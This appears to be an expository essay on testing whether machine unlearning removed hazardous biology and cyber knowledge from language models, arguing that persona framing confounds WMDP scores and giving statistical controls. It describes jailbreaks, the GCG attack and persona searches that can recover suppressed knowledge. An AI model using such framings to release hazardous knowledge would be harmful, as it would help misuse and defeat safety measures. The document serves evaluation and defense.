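# Persona framing as a confound in measuring whether dangerous capabilities were removed

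## How removal of a dangerous capability is tested, and where a persona enters the test

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it learns from its training data is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of this knowledge is dangerous. A model trained on enough virology may be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and one trained on enough material about software flaws may help someone break into computers. Machine unlearning is a family of techniques that change a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The model is called the base model before this change and the unlearned model after it.

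Besides unlearning, developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, though people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. They can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but for an existing model this means training again from the start. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning on the grounds that even a successful jailbreak yields little if the model no longer has the knowledge.

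Checking that the knowledge is gone is harder, because the usual check is a multiple-choice test in one fixed wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. Their answers can change when the prompt gives them a persona, a role such as "you are a virologist". If an unlearned model fails the test as normally worded but does well when the prompt casts it as an expert, then the low score was at least partly due to the wording, and some of the knowledge was never removed.

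### How the main methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text to be forgotten less probable instead of more. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, based their method LLMU on gradient ascent. They added a term that pairs harmful prompts with mismatched answers, and used a set of ordinary prompts to protect general performance. They wanted only to stop unwanted output, and they accepted nonsense strings as a success. They also found that training statistics didn't reliably show how the model would behave. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the loss on harmful samples (a measure of how improbable the model finds them) had passed 60 after about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. It didn't return only blank space until after about 1,000 batches.

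Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever, and the damage spreads to the rest of the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers NPO as a "drop-in fix". NPO treats each text to be forgotten as the losing answer in a comparison that has no winner. In the form given by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, the loss for one answer works out to

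(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's probability in the changed model divided by its probability in the base model, and β is a positive constant. As r approaches zero the curve flattens, so the push on the weights fades once the answer has become unlikely.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), developed by Li and colleagues, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer. On hazardous text, RMU trains the activations at one layer towards a random direction, fixed in advance and scaled up, so that later layers have trouble processing them. On harmless text, it keeps the activations close to the base model's. An earlier version, CUT, steered the activations in a "novice-like direction". Li and colleagues dropped that direction after finding that the effect came from the size of the activations, whatever their direction.

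In ELM, Erasure of Language Memory, the novice is essential. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the observation that the opening words of a prompt act like a label for the text that follows. A passage on pathogens is more probable after a line announcing a specialist than after a line announcing a beginner. ELM measures both probabilities in the base model and trains the new model towards

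P_new(text) ∝ P_base(text) · [P_base(text | novice) / P_base(text | expert)]^η

with η setting the strength of the effect. Words typical of the expert become rarer and words typical of the novice more common. So a persona is already part of this method before any tester writes one, and an expert persona at test time pulls on the very contrast that the training used.

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), or WHP, trains a model on substitute answers that it might have given if the novels had not been in its training data. When asked who Harry Potter is, the base model named the hero of J. K. Rowling's series, while the retrained model described a British actor, writer and director. The paper classifies its method as "approximate unlearning".

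### The WMDP test

Most work on removing hazardous knowledge measures success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues released along with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The questions ask about precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, and the team cut whatever its experts judged sensitive. The first release had 4,157 questions. According to the project's notes, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, the April 2024 revision addressed formatting and encoding faults and removed some cybersecurity questions, so the earliest scores are not exactly comparable with later ones.

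The standard template is the fixed wording in which testers normally put these questions. With a harmless question in it, it looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.

In which part of a plant cell does photosynthesis take place?
A. Nucleus
B. Chloroplast
C. Ribosome
D. Cell wall
Answer:
```

The scoring software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. Every question therefore gets an answer, even from a model that would produce gibberish or a refusal if left to write freely. Guessing would score 25%, the chance level.

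A broken model would also score 25%, so testers also check the knowledge that unlearning should have left intact, usually with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models before and after unlearning.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | Li and colleagues |
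| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | Gandikota and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | none | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | Gandikota and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | Gandikota and colleagues |
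| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | Gandikota and colleagues |

LLMU did badly on both counts, lowering general ability by 13 points and hazardous biology by only about 4. RMU did well on Zephyr and Yi but much less well on Llama, though the Llama result comes from a rival team. The best results are close to chance but still above it. Guessing on 1,273 questions would score within about 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time, so a score of 31.2% is more than guessing would explain, perhaps because general biology is enough to answer some of the questions. The MMLU average also doesn't show losses in individual subjects. Under RMU, Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary textbook material, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

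### What the authors took a low score to show

Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They were more careful about high scores, since a model may know the facts and still be unable to assemble them into a working plan. The Center for AI Safety, which led the project, said more bluntly in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that CUT "removes hazardous knowledge".

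They backed the claim with more than the score. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer of the RMU models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that forces an answer, on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG got the base Yi-34B to answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still gave gibberish after 2,500. The first version of this experiment used CUT for the unlearning, and the later one used RMU. On 122 biology questions held back as too sensitive to publish, scores before and after unlearning tracked those on the public set.

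In the last check, training an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity texts it was meant to forget restored its WMDP score. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore concludes that RMU does not protect models whose weights are public, and limits its claim to models that a company hosts and outsiders can only query through an interface.

The jailbreak test used only two prompts, and none of the four checks gave the model a role or told it who was asking. This omission matters most when the model is hosted, because outsiders cannot access the weights but can write nearly anything in the prompt.

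Decisions can depend on these results. Li and colleagues proposed that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the base model for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods and still treated a biology score close to 25% as the sign of effective forgetting. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, last revised in February 2026, is a ready-made version of the test hosted on a UK government software site. It describes the test as both a measure of hazardous knowledge and a benchmark for methods that remove that knowledge.

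### A template without a persona is still a framing

Framing means everything in a prompt except the content of the question. The standard template assigns no role and mentions no user, but it still frames the question. Its first line introduces an exam with answers and names the subject, and its layout calls for a single letter next. Li and colleagues knew that wording affects scores, so they fixed it with a standard software package. This makes models comparable with one another but does not show how any of them would score under a different wording.

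Testers do not all use the same neutral wording. The Inspect Evals version has no exam heading. It tells the model to answer the question by writing "ANSWER" followed by a letter, and it scores what the model writes. An unlearned model that produces gibberish would presumably fail such a question, whereas the standard method would still extract a letter, which has a one-in-four chance of being correct. Two testers could therefore report different scores for the same weights even if neither mentioned a persona.

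People use "persona" and "framing" loosely for at least four changes to a prompt. With the photosynthesis question they would look like this:

- A model persona is a role for the model: "You are a botanist."
- A claimed user identity is a statement about the person asking: "I teach biology at a secondary school."
- A stated purpose gives the reason for the question or the test: "This quiz checks whether our teaching software works."
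- A change of format or language leaves the people and the purpose alone. The tester drops the four options and asks for a sentence, or translates the question into French.

These prompt changes are worth testing separately because they may affect the model in different ways. If prompts act as labels, as Gandikota and colleagues describe, "you are a botanist" should make botanical text more probable whether or not the model is reluctant to answer. A claimed profession might instead persuade a cautious model that the request is legitimate. A stated purpose could matter if the model behaves differently when the prompt describes a test. Translation could move a question outside the range of text used in the unlearning training. These mechanisms are guesses, and a single prompt can combine several changes, such as a "virologist" persona and a new answer format. If an experiment changes both at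 once, it cannot show which one changed the score.

### Removal, suppression and the confound

A capability is removed when the knowledge is no longer in the weights, so no prompt can bring it out, and suppressed when the knowledge remains but the model does not express it under some prompts. The ideal for removal is a never-taught model, trained from the start without the hazardous material. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as matching the outputs of such a model as closely as possible. Because this definition concerns outputs, a model could satisfy it on every prompt anyone tried and still hold the knowledge.

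*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier checks each prompt, and if the prompt seems to concern forbidden material, the system garbles its numerical representation before the model processes it. The outputs come close to those of a model that was never taught the material, and for multiple-choice questions the designers can tune the garbling towards random guessing. The model still has all the knowledge, so any prompt whose framing gets it past the classifier reaches an intact model.

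Methods that do change the weights are harder to classify. Ren and colleagues sort them by intention, with gradient ascent and NPO among the attempts at removal and RMU among the attempts at suppression. This fits poorly with the original papers, since Li and colleagues presented RMU as a way of removing knowledge and Yao and colleagues asked only that bad outputs stop. The intention may matter little, because Ren and colleagues report growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge behave like suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, warns that apparent success on standard metrics may be "redistribution rather than removal". In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) object that many techniques add wrong or irrelevant information on top of the old, which hides the knowledge but leaves it open to probing. The British actor called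 Harry Potter looks like an example.

Gu and colleagues found an example of suppression in a method that trains models to reply "I don't know". The model often declined to answer open questions about the forbidden subject, but when given four options, it still picked the right one far too often. They call what remains "masked knowledge". The standard multiple-choice template revealed more than open questions in this case, but it may not always do so.

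A confound is a second factor that changes along with the one under study and could produce the same result by itself. A comparison of WMDP scores before and after unlearning can have a confound even though the wording of the questions stays the same, because unlearning can change both what the weights contain and how the model responds to that particular wording. Suppose a model's biology score on the standard template drops from 64% to 30%. Either change could produce that drop. If the knowledge is gone, an expert persona or a change of format should leave the score near 30%. If the training only made the model answer badly when text resembles a hazardous exam question, one of those changes might raise the score to 60%. Such a rise towards the base model's score is called recovery. A rise alone doesn't show that the knowledge remained, because a persona may also raise the score of a model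 that has unlearned nothing, and a tester has to measure that effect separately.

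## What a low score under one framing can and cannot prove

A score of 27% on WMDP's biology questions in the standard template is a fact about one model and one wording. People who read it usually want to conclude something larger. Four conclusions are open to them, in rising order of strength:

1. There is no recovery under this framing.
2. There is no recovery under most framings from a stated population.
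3. There is no recovery under any framing.
4. Nothing of the knowledge is left in the weights.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that more ambitious claims need stronger evidence, and lists as a common failure using evidence for a modest claim to support a bolder one. This mistake is easy to make with unlearning, because "the model no longer knows this" could mean any of the four.

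### What evidence each claim needs

Testing a model under one framing is enough to support a claim about that framing. The tester asks the base model and the unlearned model the same questions and reports both scores. The WMDP results in the previous section come from this kind of test, with the standard template as the framing.

A claim about most framings needs a defined population and a random sample from it. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that divides the variation in scores among its sources, calls this population the universe of admissible observations. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on rating student writing with language models, stresses that choosing which prompts count as admissible is a substantive decision. "All prompts that users sent last month" and "all prompts that give the model a scientific profession" are different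 populations, and a model might recover the capability under less than 1% of the prompts in the first and 40% of those in the second.

Repeating the same prompt does little to show whether a score would hold for other prompts and models. In Kishore's worked example, five runs of one prompt on one model agreed closely, with a reliability of .91 to .94. The coefficient for generalizing from a single run to other prompts and models was .74, and using five runs raised it only to .78. Kishore used artificial data, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe any real model.

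Even a sound claim about most framings doesn't show how a model will score under any particular one. A model could score 25% under 95% of the framings in a population and still reach 60% whenever the prompt mentions a virologist.

A single framing that brings the knowledge back refutes the claim that no framing does, but no number of failed framings can prove that claim. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10^450 different prompts of 100 pieces, and testers can try almost none of them. They also can't safely infer the result for an untested prompt from similar prompts, since changing one word sometimes moves a score by tens of points. People who want the knowledge will search for a prompt that works, as the GCG attack does, rather than sample prompts at random. Any definition of success that requires knowledge to stay inaccessible in every context has the same problem.

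If knowledge has been removed from a model's weights, no framing can recover it. But a low score under every framing does not prove removal, because the weights could still hold the knowledge in a form that no prompt reaches but that a little further training makes usable again. Tests with prompts can therefore refute a claim of removal but cannot establish it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes a similar point about measures based on outputs, which can overestimate success when traces remain in a model's internal representations. It recommends comparing those representations with the ones in a model retrained without the data to be erased.

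High scores are much more informative than low ones. A model may get questions wrong because it lacks the knowledge, because of the wording, or because it is answering in character. But guessing cannot explain a score of 45% on 1,273 four-option questions, which is more than 16 standard errors above chance. If the prompt doesn't give away answers and the questions require hazardous knowledge, a model with that score must have had the knowledge.

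### Measurement invariance, with framing as the condition

Psychologists face a related problem when they give one test to different groups of people. If two groups of equal ability get different scores, the test is picking up something besides ability. Measurement invariance is the property that excludes this. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate the definition that Meredith gave in 1993. Scores X are measurement invariant with respect to a group g if

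F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score, every level of ability y and every group. Here ξ is the ability, which nobody observes directly, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the scores. Among people at the same level of ability, in other words, knowing someone's group would not help to predict that person's score.

Framing can take the place of the group. Let X be a model's answers to the biology questions, ξ its hazardous knowledge and f the framing. Invariance then requires

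F(X | ξ = y, f) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every framing f. With people this is hard to check, because researchers must estimate ability from the same sort of answers that they are trying to validate. Language models allow a shortcut. A prompt does not change the weights, so the knowledge stored in them is the same under every framing. If one model scores 27% in the standard template and 45% with a persona, and chance can't explain the difference, then invariance has failed, whatever the model really knows.

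Some failures do little harm. Sühr and colleagues write the score on question i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where α_i is a baseline, λ_i is how strongly the score depends on ability and ε_i is noise. A persona that raises the baseline by three points for every model leaves the gap between the base model and the unlearned model as it was. A persona that changes λ_i changes the gap, and with it the apparent amount of unlearning.

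Comparing scores before and after unlearning also requires invariance between models, meaning that a base model and an unlearned model with equal knowledge would score the same in the standard template. They would not if unlearning had only taught the unlearned model to answer hazardous exam questions badly. Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between groups. Lin applies this condition to comparisons between models and between systematically varied sets of prompts, where testers may need to establish invariance before they interpret a difference in scores as a difference in what the test is meant to measure.

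A persona can change what the test measures. *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models fill in a questionnaire on stigma, calls this "construct drift". A model told to play a beginner may answer wrongly because it plays the beginner well, and its low score would then measure acting. Only roles that would give the right answer are of much use in a test of removal.

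### The interaction, with a worked example

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write a score as the sum of true performance, an effect of the wording and random noise. To compare two models, it helps to divide the wording effect into a part that all models share and a part peculiar to each model. The score of model m under framing f is then

S(m, f) = θ_m + w_f + d_mf + noise

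where θ_m is the model's true performance, w_f is the shared effect of the framing and d_mf is the effect peculiar to that model and framing.

Call the unlearned model U, the base model B, the standard template s and the persona p. The persona's effect on the unlearned model is S(U, p) − S(U, s). True performance drops out of this difference, because θ_U is in both scores. The persona's effect on the base model is S(B, p) − S(B, s), where θ_B drops out in the same way. Subtracting one effect from the other also removes the shared part, w_p − w_s. What remains is the interaction:

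I = [S(U, p) − S(U, s)] − [S(B, p) − S(B, s)]

Apart from noise, the interaction is zero if the persona affects both models equally, and positive if it helps the unlearned model more. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Standard template | With persona | Effect of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 64% | −2 points |
| Unlearned model | 27% | 45% | +18 points |
| Gap between them | 39 points | 19 points | |

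The interaction is 18 − (−2) = 20 points, which is also how much the gap shrinks, from 39 points to 19. In the standard template, unlearning seems to have removed 39 points of hazardous biology capability, but about half of that loss disappears when the prompt includes a persona.

Percentages of correct answers include lucky guesses, so a second calculation is useful. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (score − 25%)/75%. Dividing the unlearned model's k by the base model's k cancels the 75%, and leaves the share of the base model's above-chance knowledge that the unlearned model can still show:

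(S(U, f) − 25) / (S(B, f) − 25)

The score is 2/41 (about 5%) with the standard template and 20/39 (about 51%) with the persona. A developer who tested only the standard template would report that 95% of the knowledge was gone.

These two measures can disagree. If the persona had also raised the base model's score by 18 points, from 66% to 84%, the interaction would be zero, but the unlearned model would still score 45% and the share would be 20/59, or about 34%. A zero interaction means only that unlearning did not change how the model responds to the persona, so the knowledge may remain. To find out whether it does, the tester has to compare the highest score the unlearned model can reach with the score a model without the knowledge would get under the same prompt.

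### Controls

A rise in the unlearned model's score under a persona is ambiguous by itself, because it has several possible explanations and each needs its own check. The persona may have brought out suppressed knowledge, or it may help any model take tests, for instance by making it read the options more carefully. The rise may also be due to chance, or any extra text before the question might have had the same effect.

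The base model shows how the persona affects a model that has had no knowledge removed, but it starts from a high score and has less room to improve than a model near chance. Suppose a persona helps models rule out absurd options, and so corrects a tenth of all wrong answers. A base model at 66% would gain 3.4 points and an unlearned model at 27% would gain 7.3. The difference between these gains, the interaction, would be nearly 4 points even if the unlearned model had no hidden hazardous knowledge.

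A model that was never taught the material avoids this difficulty, because it also starts near chance. If the persona raises its score from 26% to 29% and the unlearned model's from 27% to 45%, good test-taking explains about 3 points of the unlearned model's 18-point rise, but hardly all of it. If the never-taught model also climbs to 45%, the rise is no evidence that the unlearned model kept anything. The drawback is having to train another model.

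*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on this reference. The researchers trained 502 models, leaving out one chosen training example at a time, so they knew for certain which example each model had never learned from. When they examined the models' outputs, they failed to detect many of these deletions. They also showed mathematically that a partial deletion can look complete if the evaluator compares it only with models that kept everything. They deleted only single examples or small sets, far less than a field of biology. Still, comparing an unlearned model with its base model is the kind of comparison they warn about, because the base model has kept everything.

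To separate the effect of the persona from the effect of extra text, evaluators can put a neutral passage of the same length, such as a description of a railway timetable, in the same place in the prompt. If the neutral passage raises the unlearned model's score from 27% to 41% and the persona raises it to 45%, only 4 of the 18 points are due to the role. The model had the knowledge in either case, so the control doesn't support a claim of removal. It shows whether the low score under the standard template came from the absence of a persona or from something about the bare template that any opening paragraph disturbs.

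Evidence suggests that such incidental features matter. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires, combining five personas with equivalent rewordings of each part of the prompt. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols for the answer options shifted the responses more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. On a substantial share of the questions, changes that preserved the meaning explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. Knowledge tests may be steadier because their questions have right answers, but an experiment with only one wording per persona could not show whether they are.

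When the model writes out its answers, the tester also needs the response rate, which is the share of questions it gives a scorable answer to. A model that answers only 40% of the questions and gets 66% of those right scores 26.4% overall. That score looks like guessing, even though the model is as accurate as the base model when it answers. A persona that only got the model to answer every question would then seem to restore the knowledge.

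### How many framings are enough

Suppose that a tester draws n framings at random from a stated population and finds no recovery under any of them. Let q be the true share of the population under which the model recovers. The probability of drawing n framings without a single recovery is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Framings tried, none with recovery | 95% upper bound on the share that recover |
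|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So even if ten personas fail to recover the capability, a quarter of all framings in the population could still recover it. For larger samples the upper bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many framings. It never reaches zero, so no number of failed framings sampled this way can prove that every framing would fail. A bound of 1% may reassure a company worried about accidents with ordinary users, but it should provide little reassurance about someone who can send thousands of different prompts.

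The formula assumes that the test detects every recovery. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound for 59 framings rises from 5% to about 6%. The formula also assumes independent draws. Fifty-nine variations on "you are a virologist" are closer to one draw than to 59, and Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the error the exercise is meant to measure.

The standard template is not a random draw. Jo and Wilson argue that benchmark writers phrase their questions in related ways, so the wording effects don't average out. They prove that true performance then can't be identified from the scores, because adding any constant to the performance and subtracting it from the wording effect gives the same results. A score of 27% might come from a performance of 27% and no wording effect, or from a performance of 45% and a wording effect of −18 points. Adding more questions phrased in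 the same style will not separate the two.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reaches a similar result from the side of error bars. In simplified form, the variance of an average score over N questions and V prompts is

σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_question×prompt/(N·V) + …

The second term does not depend on N, so with one prompt it stays at its full size even with a million questions. Meanwhile, the usual confidence interval keeps narrowing around an answer that may be wrong. Messing tested this with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, using one judge model and one prompt. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, and did better at 100.

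### The best of many framings

Trying many framings creates the opposite risk, that a tester mistakes luck for recovered capability. A model that guesses on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions scores 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/1,273), or 1.2 points. If a tester makes 20 independent runs and reports the highest score, that score will average 27%, about 1.87 standard errors above chance. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, the best of 20 would average 29%. Messing gives the general rule that the expected inflation is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables times the standard deviation of a single run. With 20 runs on the biology questions, guessing has less than a 5% chance of producing a best score above about 28.4%.

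Taking the best answer to each question separately inflates the score much more. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94. A "worst case" figure for a multiple-choice test should therefore use one framing for all the questions, or the tester should score a model that was never taught the material in the same way for comparison.

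The runs aren't independent, because testers normally ask the same questions under every framing. This wouldn't matter if a model without the knowledge guessed at random each time, but such a model has habits, such as favouring the letter C or the longest option, that carry over from one framing to the next. If those habits happen to match the answer key, scores rise under every framing. With a correlation of ρ between the runs, the best score's average excess over chance is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.5 the best of 20 averages 26.6% instead of 27.3%. But agreement between framings becomes weaker evidence, because a score of 28% under all 20 may come from a single habit that happens to match the key. Lin lists treating such dependent observations as independent among the common failures in research on language models.

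Using the same questions in both runs does help when the tester wants to know whether a persona changed anything, because the tester can count only the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose the persona turns 6% of the base model's answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The standard error of that 2-point drop is 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 if the two runs had used separate sets of questions. For the 20-point interaction in the worked example, the standard error would be about 2.7 points if all four runs used separate questions, and normally smaller if they shared them, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

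The choice of questions adds uncertainty when a conclusion extends beyond the questions tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. An interval for the wider universe must be larger because it accounts for how the questions were selected. A claim that a model has lost hazardous biology knowledge is about the wider universe. All 20 framings use the same 1,273 questions, so adding a 21st would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from selecting those questions.

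### The case for one fixed template

There are good reasons to test with only one wording. Li and colleagues fixed the template so that results would be comparable. If one laboratory tests RMU with a virologist persona and another tests ELM without one, nobody can tell whether the methods or the prompts caused a difference in scores. A fixed template also prevents developers from picking the prompt with the lowest score and critics from picking the one with the highest.

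Testing many framings also requires far more answers. Comparing nine unlearning methods and a base model on biology takes about 12,700 answers in the standard template and about 751,000 with 59 framings, before adding any control for neutral text.

A low score on plain questions is also relevant to ordinary use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government bodies, recommends that tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Few people introduce a biology question by assigning the model an elaborate role, so if plain questions produce nothing hazardous, most users will get nothing hazardous either.

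Wording may not matter much. When Messing tried four prompts on MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the choice of prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimate. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to be cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%, which suggests that some reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of scoring.

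Most of this is right about comparisons between intact models, but it carries over badly to unlearned ones. There was no reason to expect Messing's models to respond differently to one exam heading than to another, whereas an unlearned model has been deliberately trained to give bad answers to certain text. A fixed template keeps the wording constant, but the wording can still affect each model differently, and the interaction measures that difference. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a large difference of this sort. Taking the worst case over paraphrases of each question, it found that the standard test could underestimate the knowledge left in unlearned models by up to 43%, with RMU as the extreme case. The paper used a judge model to mark the answers, so guessing would have inflated the worst case much less than on a four-option test.

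Ordinary use is also the wrong standard for this test. Developers remove hazardous biology knowledge because of the few people who would misuse it, and those people have a reason to try different prompts.

### Testing with many prompts

Even the argument from comparability is weaker than it looks. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with large collections of paraphrased instructions, about 6.5 million instances in all. On 15 of the 25 tasks for which they generated paraphrases automatically, they found pairs of valid instructions that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's score by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46. A ranking from one template may therefore be comparable only with other rankings from that template. Their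 main experiments used models of at most 15 billion parameters, which are old by now, and newer models may well be less sensitive to wording.

Jo and Wilson found the same weakness in absolute scores. They compared original benchmark questions with varied rewordings in 56 combinations of model and task, and the original wording gave a biased estimate in 38 of them. The bias reached 15 points and went in both directions, so no standard correction would remove it.

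Mizrahi and colleagues propose choosing how to summarize scores across many prompts based on what the summary is for. The average over all instructions suits a developer who wants to know how robust a model is, while the maximum suits someone who will build a product around the single best instruction. On a rhyming task, two models reached 74% with their best instruction but averaged 17% and 15%. An unlearned model with that profile on hazardous biology would look safe on average but be dangerous in the hands of anyone who found the right prompt. The average therefore bears on the claim that a capability is absent under most framings, and the maximum on the claim that it is absent under all of them.

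Their third summary multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between maximum and average. This gives higher scores to consistent models, which makes sense when rating a product but is misleading when measuring a hazard. The model with a maximum of 74% and an average of 17% would get 0.43 × 0.74, or about 32%, and would appear less dangerous because its dangerous knowledge is harder to find.

How to summarize the scores is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers care about the capability a benchmark score is supposed to estimate, not the score itself. For WMDP, that capability is giving hazardous knowledge to someone who is free to choose the prompt. The multiple-choice format measures only part of this. *Large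 Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) concludes that multiple-choice tests alone can overstate the success of unlearning and can also hide damage to knowledge that the model should have kept.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring rules should always be the same for every model, but that the strictness of the prompts should depend on the goal. Testing what a model is capable of requires looking for prompts that suit it, because a poor result with an unsuitable prompt reveals little. For assessing risk, the guide suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. It does not cover deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, so its advice applies to a persona search by a cooperative tester but not to the whole range of jailbreaks.

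To avoid the inflated best-of-many score, the guide recommends searching for good prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another. The search set can be small, which also saves much of the computation. Mizrahi and colleagues tried each instruction on only 100 randomly chosen items. For a model guessing at chance, the score on 100 four-option questions has a standard error of 4.3 points, so a rise to 45% would stand out even among 59 framings, but a rise to 32% would not. Screening 59 framings this way takes 5,900 answers per model, fewer than five full runs of the biology test. The tester can then put the remaining 1,173 questions to the base model and the unlearned model, under both the most promising framing and the standard template.

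## Evidence from human testing: whether identity and framing change scores

Psychologists have studied whether the framing of a test can change a person's score without changing what the person knows. They changed the stated purpose of a test, drew attention to one side of the test taker's identity, or had people imagine an expert's life before answering questions. The early experiments reported large effects, but most of these effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

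### Presenting a test as a measure of ability

Stereotype threat is the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group. Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, proposed that this risk lowers Black students' scores on difficult tests. They gave 114 Black and white Stanford undergraduates the same 30 hard verbal problems, mostly from study guides for a graduate admissions exam. One group read that the problems were a genuine test of their verbal abilities. A second group read that the research was about how people solve problems, and a third read the same thing with encouragement to treat the test as a challenge.

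Black students correctly answered 42.0% of the problems they attempted when told the test measured ability and 54.6% when told it was research on problem solving. White students correctly answered 51.9% and 51.8%, respectively. Describing the test as a measure of ability therefore lowered Black students' accuracy by 12.6 points and raised white students' by 0.1, an interaction of −12.7 points. With only about 19 students in each group, the interaction was not statistically significant for either accuracy or the number of correct answers. It was significant in a second experiment with 40 women, ten in each group.

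In a later experiment, the instructions never presented the test as a measure of ability. The only difference was whether a short questionnaire beforehand ended by asking for the student's race. With 11 students in each group, Black students who had to record their race got fewer problems right than those who did not, and the interaction was again significant. Steele and Aronson repeated this comparison with 20 Black students. Those who recorded their race averaged 4.4 correct answers, and the others averaged 7.7.

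Much of that shortfall came from speed. The students who recorded their race answered 13.2 problems with 33.4% accuracy, and the others answered 20.1 with 39.5% accuracy. If the first group had answered 20.1 problems at their own accuracy, they would have got about 6.7 right, so roughly two-thirds of the gap in correct answers came from answering fewer problems. A language model's score can also fall because it answers fewer questions, and this can be mistaken for lower accuracy.

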